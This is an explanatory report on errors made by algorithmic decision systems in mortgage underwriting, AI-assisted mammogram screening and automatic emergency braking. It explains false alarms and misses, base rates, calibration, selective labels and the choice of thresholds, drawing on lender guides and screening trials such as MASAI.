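# Algorithmic Errors in Consequential Decisions: Mortgages, Medical Detection and Automated Driving

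## How a loan system, a mammogram reader and an automatic brake reach a decision

An algorithmic decision system is a program that computes a number from measurements of a case and uses it to recommend or take an action. US mortgage lenders run most applications through one. Some Swedish hospitals use one to sort mammograms, the X-ray images that radiologists search for breast cancer, and most new cars have one that can apply the brakes. All of these systems make mistakes, which can lead a bank to reject someone who would have repaid, leave a tumour unnoticed or make a car brake hard for a shadow. Explaining such a mistake starts with knowing what the software computed and who or what acted on the result.

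Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) gives the example of a home buyer with a short credit history, heavy use of existing credit and large debts relative to income. The lender's software returns "Caution", with a message that another $25,100 of down payment might change the result to "Accept". In the Swedish city of Linköping, software gives a woman's mammogram a score of 8 out of 10, so two radiologists read it. Only one would have read it if the score had been 7. On an ordinary street, a driver doing 50 km/h is looking at a phone when the car is 30 metres from a stopped van. The car sounds a warning, and just over a second later, with 14 metres left, it brakes by itself.

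### The mortgage

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Each company supplies software that lenders can use to check in advance whether it will buy a loan. Lenders also run most of the loans they keep through such software.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, describe the usual mortgage application process. The buyer submits an application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. A loan officer helps prepare the documents but does not make the credit decision. An automated underwriting system assesses the application against credit and eligibility rules and returns a recommendation. A human underwriter in a separate department reviews the documents and makes the final decision.

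The most common of these systems is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU). Its formula is secret, but Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists its inputs. The credit report supplies the length of the credit history, the share of card limits in use, foreclosures, recent applications for credit and late payments. A payment that was 30 days late within the last three months counts for more than one from several years ago. The application supplies the size of the down payment, the savings left after the purchase, the ratio of debts to income and the type of property. Fair-lending rules exclude race and proxies for it, such as neighbourhood. DU weighs the factors together, so a large down payment can offset a weakness elsewhere, and a high debt ratio does the most harm when other risks accompany it.

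The software uses all this to estimate the risk that the borrower will fall behind on the loan, then compares the estimate with a minimum standard. This estimate differs from the credit score that consumers know. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* announced that from November 15, 2025 the system would stop requiring a minimum credit score from an outside company and would apply Fannie Mae's own risk threshold. In June 2026 Fannie Mae changed its minimum risk standards and expected a moderate fall in approvals as a result. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2026), the change covered only files that lenders created on or after June 27, so two identical applicants could get different answers if one's lender created the file on June 26 and the other's on June 27.

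The answer covers both the loan's risk and whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as a maximum size. "Approve/Eligible" means the risk is acceptable and the loan meets the rules. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks a rule. "Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high, and corresponds to "Caution" in Freddie Mac's system, Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) lists a fourth category in its index, "Out of Scope", for loans that the software cannot assess.

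None of these phrases binds the lender. As Bhutta and colleagues explain, an underwriter may refuse a loan that passed because nobody could verify the income, because the house appraised for less than expected, or because the lender has stricter rules of its own (called overlays). An underwriter may also approve a loan that failed if the applicant has a good explanation for a problem in the credit history. After a "Refer with Caution", Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019) tells the lender to look for wrong or missing data, correct it and resubmit the file. If the result stands, the lender may still be able to underwrite the loan by hand under separate rules. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) also makes the lender responsible for finding problems the software missed, such as a foreclosure that appears on the credit report.

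So the buyer who needs $25,100 has not been refused. The buyer can look for the money or let the lender submit bank records, which may show a healthy cash flow. Freddie Mac does not guarantee a better answer in either case.

### The mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme in which the two work independently and each chooses "normal" or "recall", which means calling the woman back for further tests. If they disagree, a third, very experienced radiologist decides. Radiologists are scarce and most of the images are normal, so hospitals have reason to give a second reading only to the women most likely to need it.

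The Linköping hospital does this with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint trained it on images of confirmed cancers, harmless abnormalities and normal tissue. The program searches the four standard X-ray views, two of each breast, for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions, and gives each suspicious region a score of up to 100. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, a look-up table converts the highest of these scores into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Several mildly suspicious regions therefore do not add up to a high score. In version 1.7, a single region at 60 or above is enough for a 10, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

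Each hospital decides how to use the score. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether such software is worth its cost, reports that Linköping sends mammograms scoring 8, 9 or 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one. A large Swedish trial used the same software but assigned a second radiologist only to mammograms scoring 10. Two radiologists would therefore read a mammogram scoring 9 under Linköping's rule, but only one would under the trial's.

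Under either rule, at least one radiologist looks at every image, and radiologists decide whether to recall the patient. The software also marks suspicious regions for them. The score has a smaller role in the US, where the medical device regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared a later version of Transpara as an aid for physicians to consult while reading images, on the condition that they should not base any decision about a patient on the software alone.

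### The brake

Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Otherwise the driver controls the car, unlike in a robotaxi, where an automated driving system does all the driving.

Many such brakes combine a camera with radar. Radar sends out radio waves and gets distance and closing speed from the echo. The camera is better for telling what an object is and which lane it occupies. Software matches the detections from one instant with those from the next, so that it can follow each object over time (engineers call this tracking), and works out which objects lie in the car's path. For each of those it can compute a time to collision:

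time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

The car in the example closes on the van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The time to collision is 2.2 seconds at 30 metres and one second at 14 metres. The formula holds only if neither vehicle changes speed, so the software has to keep recomputing the time.

How late an automatic brake can act depends on the car's speed and how quickly it can slow down. On a dry road, a car can decelerate at roughly 8 metres per second squared. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 12 metres at 50 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h. To avoid a stationary object, full braking must begin at least v/2a before the car would otherwise hit it. This is about 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h, so a time threshold that is just early enough for town driving is far too late on a motorway.

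*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, defines the stages of an automatic braking system's response. The system first warns the driver by light, sound or vibration. If the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash, it adds braking force. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes.

### The same four steps, with different room for correction

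Each system turns a measurement into a score, then acts according to which side of a threshold, chosen by a person, the score falls on. The loan system estimates the risk of falling behind on a loan, the mammogram reader gives a rank from 1 to 10, and the automatic brake calculates a number of seconds, with fewer seconds meaning more danger. All three scores order cases from harmless to dangerous.

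The systems differ most in how much time remains to act after a score crosses the threshold. An underwriter can ask for another document and wait for it. A radiologist in Linköping has roughly two minutes per woman, based on Lyth and colleagues' figure of about 29 women's images read an hour, and an automatic brake has about a second.

The time available largely determines where a person can intervene. In lending, an underwriter comes between the score and the decision and can overrule the software in either direction. In Linköping, the score automatically determines how many readers examine the mammogram, and nobody reviews that step, but a radiologist examines the mammogram before anything happens to the woman. With automatic braking, nobody reviews the score before the car brakes, and the driver can intervene only by acting first.

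Some actions are also easier to undo than others. A lender can correct a file and resubmit it, and a rejected buyer can try another lender, although the house may have gone to someone else by then. A healthy woman who is recalled goes through days of worry and further tests. If a cancer is missed, the next screening invitation in Sweden comes two years later. A car that brakes needlessly can release the brakes almost at once, but nobody can undo a collision, including one with the vehicle behind.

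### The four possible results

A system that either raises an alarm or doesn't can be right or wrong in each case. From here on, a "positive" is an alarm, meaning that the system predicts default, cancer or a collision. "Refer with Caution" is therefore a positive and "Approve" is a negative, although mortgage specialists often call an approval a positive recommendation.

An alarm where the danger was absent is a false alarm, or false positive. Silence where the danger was present is a miss, or false negative. Here are 1,000 invented cases, of which 10 are truly dangerous:

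| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 (correct alarms) | 48 (false alarms) | 56 |
| No alarm | 2 (misses) | 942 (correctly left alone) | 944 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases the system handles that are dangerous, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 942 of 990, or about 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here only 8 of 56, or 14%.

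The system got 950 of the 1,000 cases right, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But six out of seven of its alarms were false, and it missed a fifth of the dangers. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. When the danger is rare, nearly all the cases are harmless, so accuracy mostly measures how rarely the system raises a false alarm.

The low share of correct alarms comes largely from the base rate, as the formula makes plain:

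positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used where 200 cases in 1,000 were dangerous, it would raise 160 correct alarms and about 39 false ones. Its positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 80%, but its accuracy would fall from 95% to 92%. Anyone who compared the two settings by accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that the alarms had become less trustworthy.

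Real base rates can be even lower than 1%. In the Swedish figures that Lyth and colleagues use, radiologists find between five and six cancers per 1,000 women screened. Danger is rarer still for an automatic brake. If its software assessed the road ten times a second, it would make 36,000 assessments in an hour's drive, almost all of them when there was no danger. A specificity of 99.9% would still allow about 36 false alarms in that hour, which no driver would tolerate.

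Another property of a system's scores is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out positive. Suppose the system in the table had printed a probability beside each of its 56 alarms. An average of about 14% would match the actual frequency of positives. If it had printed 80% every time, the alarms would be the same, but anyone who believed the number would overestimate the danger more than fivefold.

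Many scores are not probabilities. ScreenPoint adjusted Transpara's scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score from 1 to 10. Lyth and colleagues also call this adjustment calibration, but in a different sense. A score of 10 places a woman in the most suspicious tenth, or about 100 of every 1,000 women. Screening finds five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Even if all of them were in that group, about 94 of the 100 women would not have one of these cancers.

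Fannie Mae tests Desktop Underwriter in two ways, according to *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024). One group of measures checks whether the loans that went bad had received worse ratings than the loans that did not, and another checks whether the software predicted how many loans in a given set would go bad. A system can do well on the first group and badly on the second. If it doubled every borrower's true risk, for example, it would still rank the borrowers in the right order but would predict about twice as many bad loans as occurred.

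## What makes a decision an error, and which errors are never observed

Suppose underwriting software estimates a borrower's chance of default at 5%, the lender approves the loan, and the borrower defaults two years later. In a table of alarms and dangers, this loan is a miss. Whether anyone made a mistake is harder to say, because "error" can mean three things. It can mean a bad result, here the default. It can mean a wrong prediction, such as an estimate of 5% for a kind of borrower who defaults 20% of the time. Or it can mean a decision that was wrong given what the decision-maker knew or could reasonably have found out. A case can be an error in one sense but not in the others.

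### From a bad result to a bad decision

The argument that the default proves a machine error has three premises:

1. The borrower defaulted and the lender lost money.
2. If the software had recommended against the loan, the lender would have kept the money.
3. A recommendation is an error if a different one would have turned out better.

Software can be right to approve a loan that later defaults. Suppose it correctly estimates a 5% chance of default, so that of 100 borrowers who look the same in everything the lender could check, five default. The lender can't tell those five from the other 95, so a rule that turns down one of them turns down all 100. Say a repaid loan earns the lender $10,000 and a default costs $60,000 (both figures are invented). Approving all 100 brings in $950,000 and loses $300,000, while denying all 100 brings in nothing. Approval was therefore the right decision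 for every borrower in the group, including the five who defaulted.

With these amounts, lending pays as long as the risk of default is below

gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 10,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 14%

A lender that approved someone at a known risk of 30% decided badly, even if that person repaid every cent.

The third premise can be repaired by adding that the decision-maker could have known the other choice was better. But then the default alone no longer proves the conclusion, because someone also has to show that the estimate was wrong or that the lender overlooked something. For example, if the borrower had already lost their job and a call to the employer would have revealed it, a lender that skipped the call cannot defend its decision by citing the 5% estimate.

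A single default is also weak evidence against an estimate of 5%, since that estimate allows for some defaults. Among 100 borrowers who each have a 5% risk, chance alone will usually produce between one and nine defaults. Twenty would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, so checking calibration takes many cases.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge decisions by their results even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose bypass surgery for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they had the same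 facts about the risk both times. Of the eight students asked whether the outcome ought to count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

Another of their experiments used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, because participants judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something more. In one gamble, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the surgery experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again, which matters because the original sample was so small.

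Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant. Someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the risk was high. Repeated results also give evidence about the odds, just as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck give evidence about its cards. An investigator who has the software's inputs and score has less need for such hints than a borrower judged by a secret formula, who may have nothing else to go on.

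### Three hard cases

If a lender denies 100 applicants, each with a correctly estimated 40% risk of default, 60 of them would have repaid, so 60 of the denials are false alarms. All 100 denials are still correct by the arithmetic above, which counts only the lender's money. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that defaults hurt mainly the lender, while wrongful denials hurt mainly the applicant and nobody sees them. Counting the applicant's loss too would raise the risk at which a denial makes sense, so whether a decision was wrong given the evidence depends partly on whose losses count.

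In breast screening, overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or harm in the woman's lifetime. A biopsy confirms the cancer, and the woman goes through treatment without benefiting from it. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, it is never possible to tell directly which cancers are overdiagnosed. Treating her can therefore be the right decision even though the result is bad. The software also correctly predicted what its makers had designed it to predict, which was whether there was a cancer. Confirmed cancer is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for cancer that would do harm.

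Nobody can identify individual cases of overdiagnosis, so researchers estimate how many there are. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* simulates the same women with and without screening and takes the difference in diagnoses. (Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth of abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct.) The estimate depends on how long the comparison runs, because screening also finds tumours early that would have been diagnosed later anyway. In *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a model of Dutch screening, the overdiagnosed share of these in situ tumours falls from 27.0% after two years to 19.6% after 25. A Norwegian analysis, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, instead assumes that without screening the number of cancers would have stayed at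 its early-1980s level.

Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on assumptions, so they vary widely. The review *Mammographic screening* found estimates from 0 to 54% of cancers, while the randomised trials gave 11 to 22%. *ESR Essentials* cites a more recent estimate of about 15% of the cancers that screening finds. With five or six cancers found per 1,000 women, that would be a little under one overdiagnosed woman per 1,000 screened, and any count of a mammogram reader's successes includes these cases.

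An automatic brake can stop a car for a hazard that was about to clear by itself. Suppose another car is turning across the road ahead. In 100 situations that produce identical sensor readings at the last moment when braking can help, the other car gets out of the way 90 times and stalls 10 times. Braking every time causes 90 needless stops and prevents 10 collisions. If a needless stop does far less harm than a collision, braking was right in all 100 situations, unless better sensors or tracking could have identified the 90. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what the other driver would have done if it hadn't.

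### Selective labels

The same thing happens in lending, since a lender finds out whether someone repays only by making the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this difficulty in general. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Labels are selective when the decisions under study determine which outcomes are recorded.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and denies 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 default. The lender has no outcomes for the other 300, and two very different possibilities fit its records equally well:

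| | Denied applicants would default at 15% | Denied applicants would default at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 700 approved | 35 | 35 |
| Denied, would have defaulted | 45 | 120 |
| Denied, would have repaid | 255 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 77% |
| Specificity | 72% | 79% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 40% |

The lender's files contain only the top row. The lender cannot compute its system's sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value, because each depends on the 300 missing outcomes. A million more applications handled the same way would let the lender estimate the 5% default rate among approved borrowers very precisely, but the other rows would still be unknown.

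*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to explain why the problem is one-sided. New York judges released about 74% of the defendants in the data before trial. If an algorithm would have jailed someone whom a judge released, researchers can check whether that person came back to court. They can't do this for someone whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would have released. D'Amour encountered the same problem in lending as a graduate student advising a small-loan company. An algorithm was easy to check where it was stricter than the loan officers but impossible to check directly where it was more lenient.

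Missing outcomes can also make the wrong model look best. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) compared three models on 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment was known for only 53,367 of them. Each model was scored by its average error in the worst 5% of predictions, so lower is better. On the loans with known outcomes, a model trained to give defaults double weight came first, with 0.661. When estimates for the rejected applicants were included, it came last with 0.813, while the other two scored 0.805 and 0.733. Those estimates are unreliable because nearly half the applicants had a recorded credit score below LendingClub's minimum and none of them got a loan, so there were no comparable borrowers to learn from.

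Which errors go unobserved depends on what happens after an alarm. In lending, an alarm prevents the loan, so false alarms go unseen, while misses show up as defaults. In breast screening, an alarm leads to further tests, which expose most false alarms, but a woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't get a biopsy, so a miss can stay hidden for years. If an automatic brake fails to act, the crash is evidence of the miss, but if it does act, there may be no evidence of whether braking was necessary.

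### Filling in the missing outcomes

The cheapest remedy in lending is to infer whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, which credit specialists call reject inference. The simplest versions assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. This assumption fails if staff rejected people for reasons that are not in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of applicants whom staff reject by hand because of a court judgment. A lender can instead assume that rejected applicants are riskier by some margin, but it has to guess the margin. Ehrhardt tested such methods on simulated data and on data from Crédit Agricole's consumer-loan business, and found that none was best in every test.

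Kozodoi and colleagues also found that reject inference improves a scoring model only modestly. Correcting the way lenders test a model helped more. Their method randomly assigns outcomes to rejected applicants, with probabilities based on their earlier risk scores, then computes the model's performance and averages it over many such draws. Using this method to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. The method works only if the earlier scores are roughly right for people the lender never lent to. Records of other debts can provide evidence about these people. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) describes work by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who judged rejected mortgage applicants by how they had kept up with loans such as car loans.

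A more cautious approach is to report a range. If new software would approve 100 of the 300 denied applicants, then without further assumptions we can say only that between 0 and 100 of them would default. Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how far the odds of default may differ between rejected and approved applicants with the same details. If approved applicants of some type default 5% of the time and the odds may differ by at most a factor of two, the default rate for rejected applicants of that type is between 2.6% and 9.5%. The factor of two cannot be estimated from the records, so whoever chooses it must justify it on other grounds.

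Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, whose outcomes are known, and compared two ways of choosing whom to jail next. Stricter judges jailed a further 13.0% of all defendants and cut missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have achieved the same cut by jailing only a further 6.3%. The comparison assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random, and it doesn't cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

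Lenders can also approve some applicants at random and see how many default. The lender with 300 denials could have approved 50 of those applicants this way. It would then expect seven or eight defaults if the true rate was 15% and 20 if it was 40%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At the invented amounts used earlier, the test would cost about $25,000 in the first case and $900,000 in the second, which helps explain why few lenders do it.

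Two lenders that did so got very different results. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues report that borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, against 39% of loans approved in the usual way. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender that used a computer to select rejected applicants at random and told its staff to approve them. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the resulting loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first-time loans. At an annual interest rate of 200%, the extra loans appear to have made money.

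The experiment covered only applicants near the approval cutoff, so this result does not prove that the South African lender was rejecting far too many people. Loan officers had first set aside 705 people as hopeless, and none of them got a loan. Of the 325 whom the computer then selected, staff approved just over half, presumably the ones they trusted most. Random approval shows how the people in the lottery behave, but extending the result to anyone else requires another assumption.

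In breast screening, a missed cancer can be found when a woman develops symptoms before her next invitation. Doctors call cancers diagnosed in this period interval cancers, and the large Swedish trial of Transpara used them to compare screening with and without the software. Counting them requires a register that links later diagnoses to earlier mammograms. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening because they grew quickly afterwards, so radiologists check the earlier mammograms before counting them as misses. The count also leaves out missed slow-growing tumours that cause no symptoms before the next round.

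For automatic brakes, engineers can replay a recorded event in a simulation with the braking removed. If the driver is looking at a phone 14 metres from a stopped van, at 50 km/h, full automatic braking stops the car with about two metres to spare. In a replay where the driver never looks up, the car hits the van at 50 km/h. If the driver looks up and brakes fully half a second later, it hits at about 32 km/h. The car crashes in both replays, so the brake was clearly needed, but the estimate of how much harm it prevented depends on how the engineers assume the driver would have reacted. With a pedestrian in place of the van, they would also have to assume whether the pedestrian would have stepped back in time, and that assumption could determine whether the braking counts as a rescue or a false alarm.

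## False alarms, misses and the choice of a threshold

Even a lender with complete records of who would have repaid must decide how much risk to accept from the next applicant. Lowering the risk threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but also stops more of the harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### When an alarm is worth raising

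Let p be the chance that a case is dangerous, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. An alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so raising it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Raising no alarm has an expected cost of p × C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

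p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and if it costs a hundred times as much, about 1%. So a system can be well designed and still raise mostly false alarms. At a threshold of 9%, an alarm that only just qualifies is wrong ten times out of 11 and is still worth raising. (False alarms are not always cheap, though: a needless stop by an automatic brake can itself cause a crash.)

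For a loan, this is the earlier rule of gain ÷ (gain + loss). A lender that earns $6,000 on a repaid loan and loses $60,000 on a default should deny anyone whose risk of default is above 6,000 ÷ 66,000, or about 9%. It should therefore deny a hundred applicants who each have a 15% risk, because lending to them would earn $510,000 from the 85 who repay and lose $900,000 on the 15 who don't.

This calculation leaves out the applicants' losses. Suppose a wrongful denial also costs the applicant $14,000, perhaps through years of extra rent. Adding the lender's lost $6,000 brings the total to $20,000 and raises the cut-off to 20,000 ÷ 80,000, or 25%. The same hundred people should now get loans, because the 85 who repay gain $1.19 million between them, while the lender loses $390,000.

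The two cut-offs apply to the same applicants with the same estimated risks, and differ only in whose losses they count. Collecting more data on repayment cannot settle whose losses should count. Counting the borrower's losses can also favour refusal, since a borrower who defaults may lose a home and savings. If that loss comes to $40,000, a miss costs $100,000 in total and the cut-off falls back to about 17%. A lender that bears only its own losses will stay at 9% unless a law requires otherwise or someone else covers part of those losses.

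### Can anyone put numbers on the costs?

Anyone who sets a threshold is comparing the harm of misses with the harm of false alarms, even when there is no obvious common unit for the two, as with a cancer found too late and a needless recall, or a bank's lost money and a family's lost house. Someone who raises an alarm at every risk above t is treating a miss as (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a false alarm. A lender that denies every applicant whose risk of default is above 5% is treating a default as 19 times as bad as a wrongful denial, even if no one at the company has ever made that comparison.

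The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If reasonable people put it somewhere between 5 and 20, their cut-offs will lie between about 5% and 17%. They will agree about an applicant with a 2% risk and about one with a 30% risk, and need to argue only about applicants between those cut-offs.

In practice, researchers often choose thresholds on other grounds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists several examples. In one study, the researchers chose a cut-off so that the software would dismiss about half of all examinations without a human reading. In another, they used a cut-off fixed in advance on an outside set of images. Saving work is a legitimate aim, but setting a workload target does not settle how many missed cancers would be acceptable in return.

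The planners of EDITH, a British screening trial, were more explicit. They want software to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). They set the recall limit with patient and public representatives. Software that exactly met both limits would cause one additional false alarm for each additional cancer found.

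The rule can also fail because the estimate of p is wrong. If software scores every borrower at twice their true risk, someone with a true risk of 5% is scored at 10%, and the lender with the 9% cut-off turns them down. A lender that discovers the error can correct its decisions by halving the scores or moving the cut-off to 18%. But it needs outcomes to discover the error, and it has none for the people it denied.

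The check also has to be repeated at each new place the software is used. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammogram reader at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

### Moving along the curve and improving it

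Here is one invented system at three thresholds, again with 1,000 cases of which 10 are dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 150 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, so one kind of error falls only as the other rises. As the threshold loosens, each extra danger caught also brings more false alarms. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches two more dangers and adds 33 false alarms, while moving from the middle to the loose one catches one more danger and adds 102. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the middle threshold.

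False alarms and misses can fall together only if the curve improves, for instance because the software gets better images or learns from more cases. A better system might catch nine dangers with only 48 false alarms. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found an area of 0.928 for a recent version of Transpara, and cites 0.928 and 0.921 for two rival products. A hospital can use such figures to help choose between products, but not to decide where to put the threshold.

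Moving along a curve to reduce false alarms can increase misses, as an early study shows. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, software rescored 2,257 examinations from 2011 to 2013 that had led radiologists to recall the women. Cancelling the recalls with the lowest scores would have spared about 600 women a needless recall but missed about 17 of 305 cancers. That is roughly 35 needless recalls avoided per cancer missed, which is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 35 times as bad as a needless recall.

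Software in that position can only cancel recalls, whereas in the British GEMINI study it could only add them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* explains that when radiologists had cleared a woman and the software disagreed, a panel of senior readers looked again. The University of Glasgow reported the benefit in *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. An extra check of this kind cannot prevent false alarms, however good the software is.

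Denmark seems to have reduced both misses and false alarms in breast screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with software in the national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In Germany, according to *PRAIM Studie*, radiologists using software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without software. The German radiologists chose when to use it, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed from the start.

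### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the trial of Transpara mentioned earlier, removed that doubt by assigning women at random. It was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, at four sites in southwest Sweden, a computer assigned 105,934 women either to screening with the software or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

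In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that a second radiologist read the images only when the software gave them a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists switched on these marks after a first look without them. They had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously harmless. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

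The software's alarm, a score of 10, therefore led only to a second reading. Since a false alarm at this stage adds about two minutes of reading, the threshold can be low. The radiologists applied a much stricter threshold for recalls. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,800 women in the software group scored 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group. Even among women with the top 1% of scores, they recalled just 39%. Recalling every woman who scored 10 would have produced at least 3,380 false alarms instead of 772.

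Radiologists could also see each woman's score while reading her mammogram. The researchers intended this to shift the radiologists' thresholds, making them less likely to recall a woman with a low score and more likely to recall one with a high score. The rule above supports this shift, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a high-scoring mammogram, though a wrong score can also mislead the radiologist.

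The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the software met the criterion for non-inferiority.

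Setting the margin also involved a value judgement, and Lång and colleagues say they set it with the reading workload in mind. At the usual rate, a 20% increase would mean 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The software saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, so an increase at the limit of the margin would have meant one more interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved.

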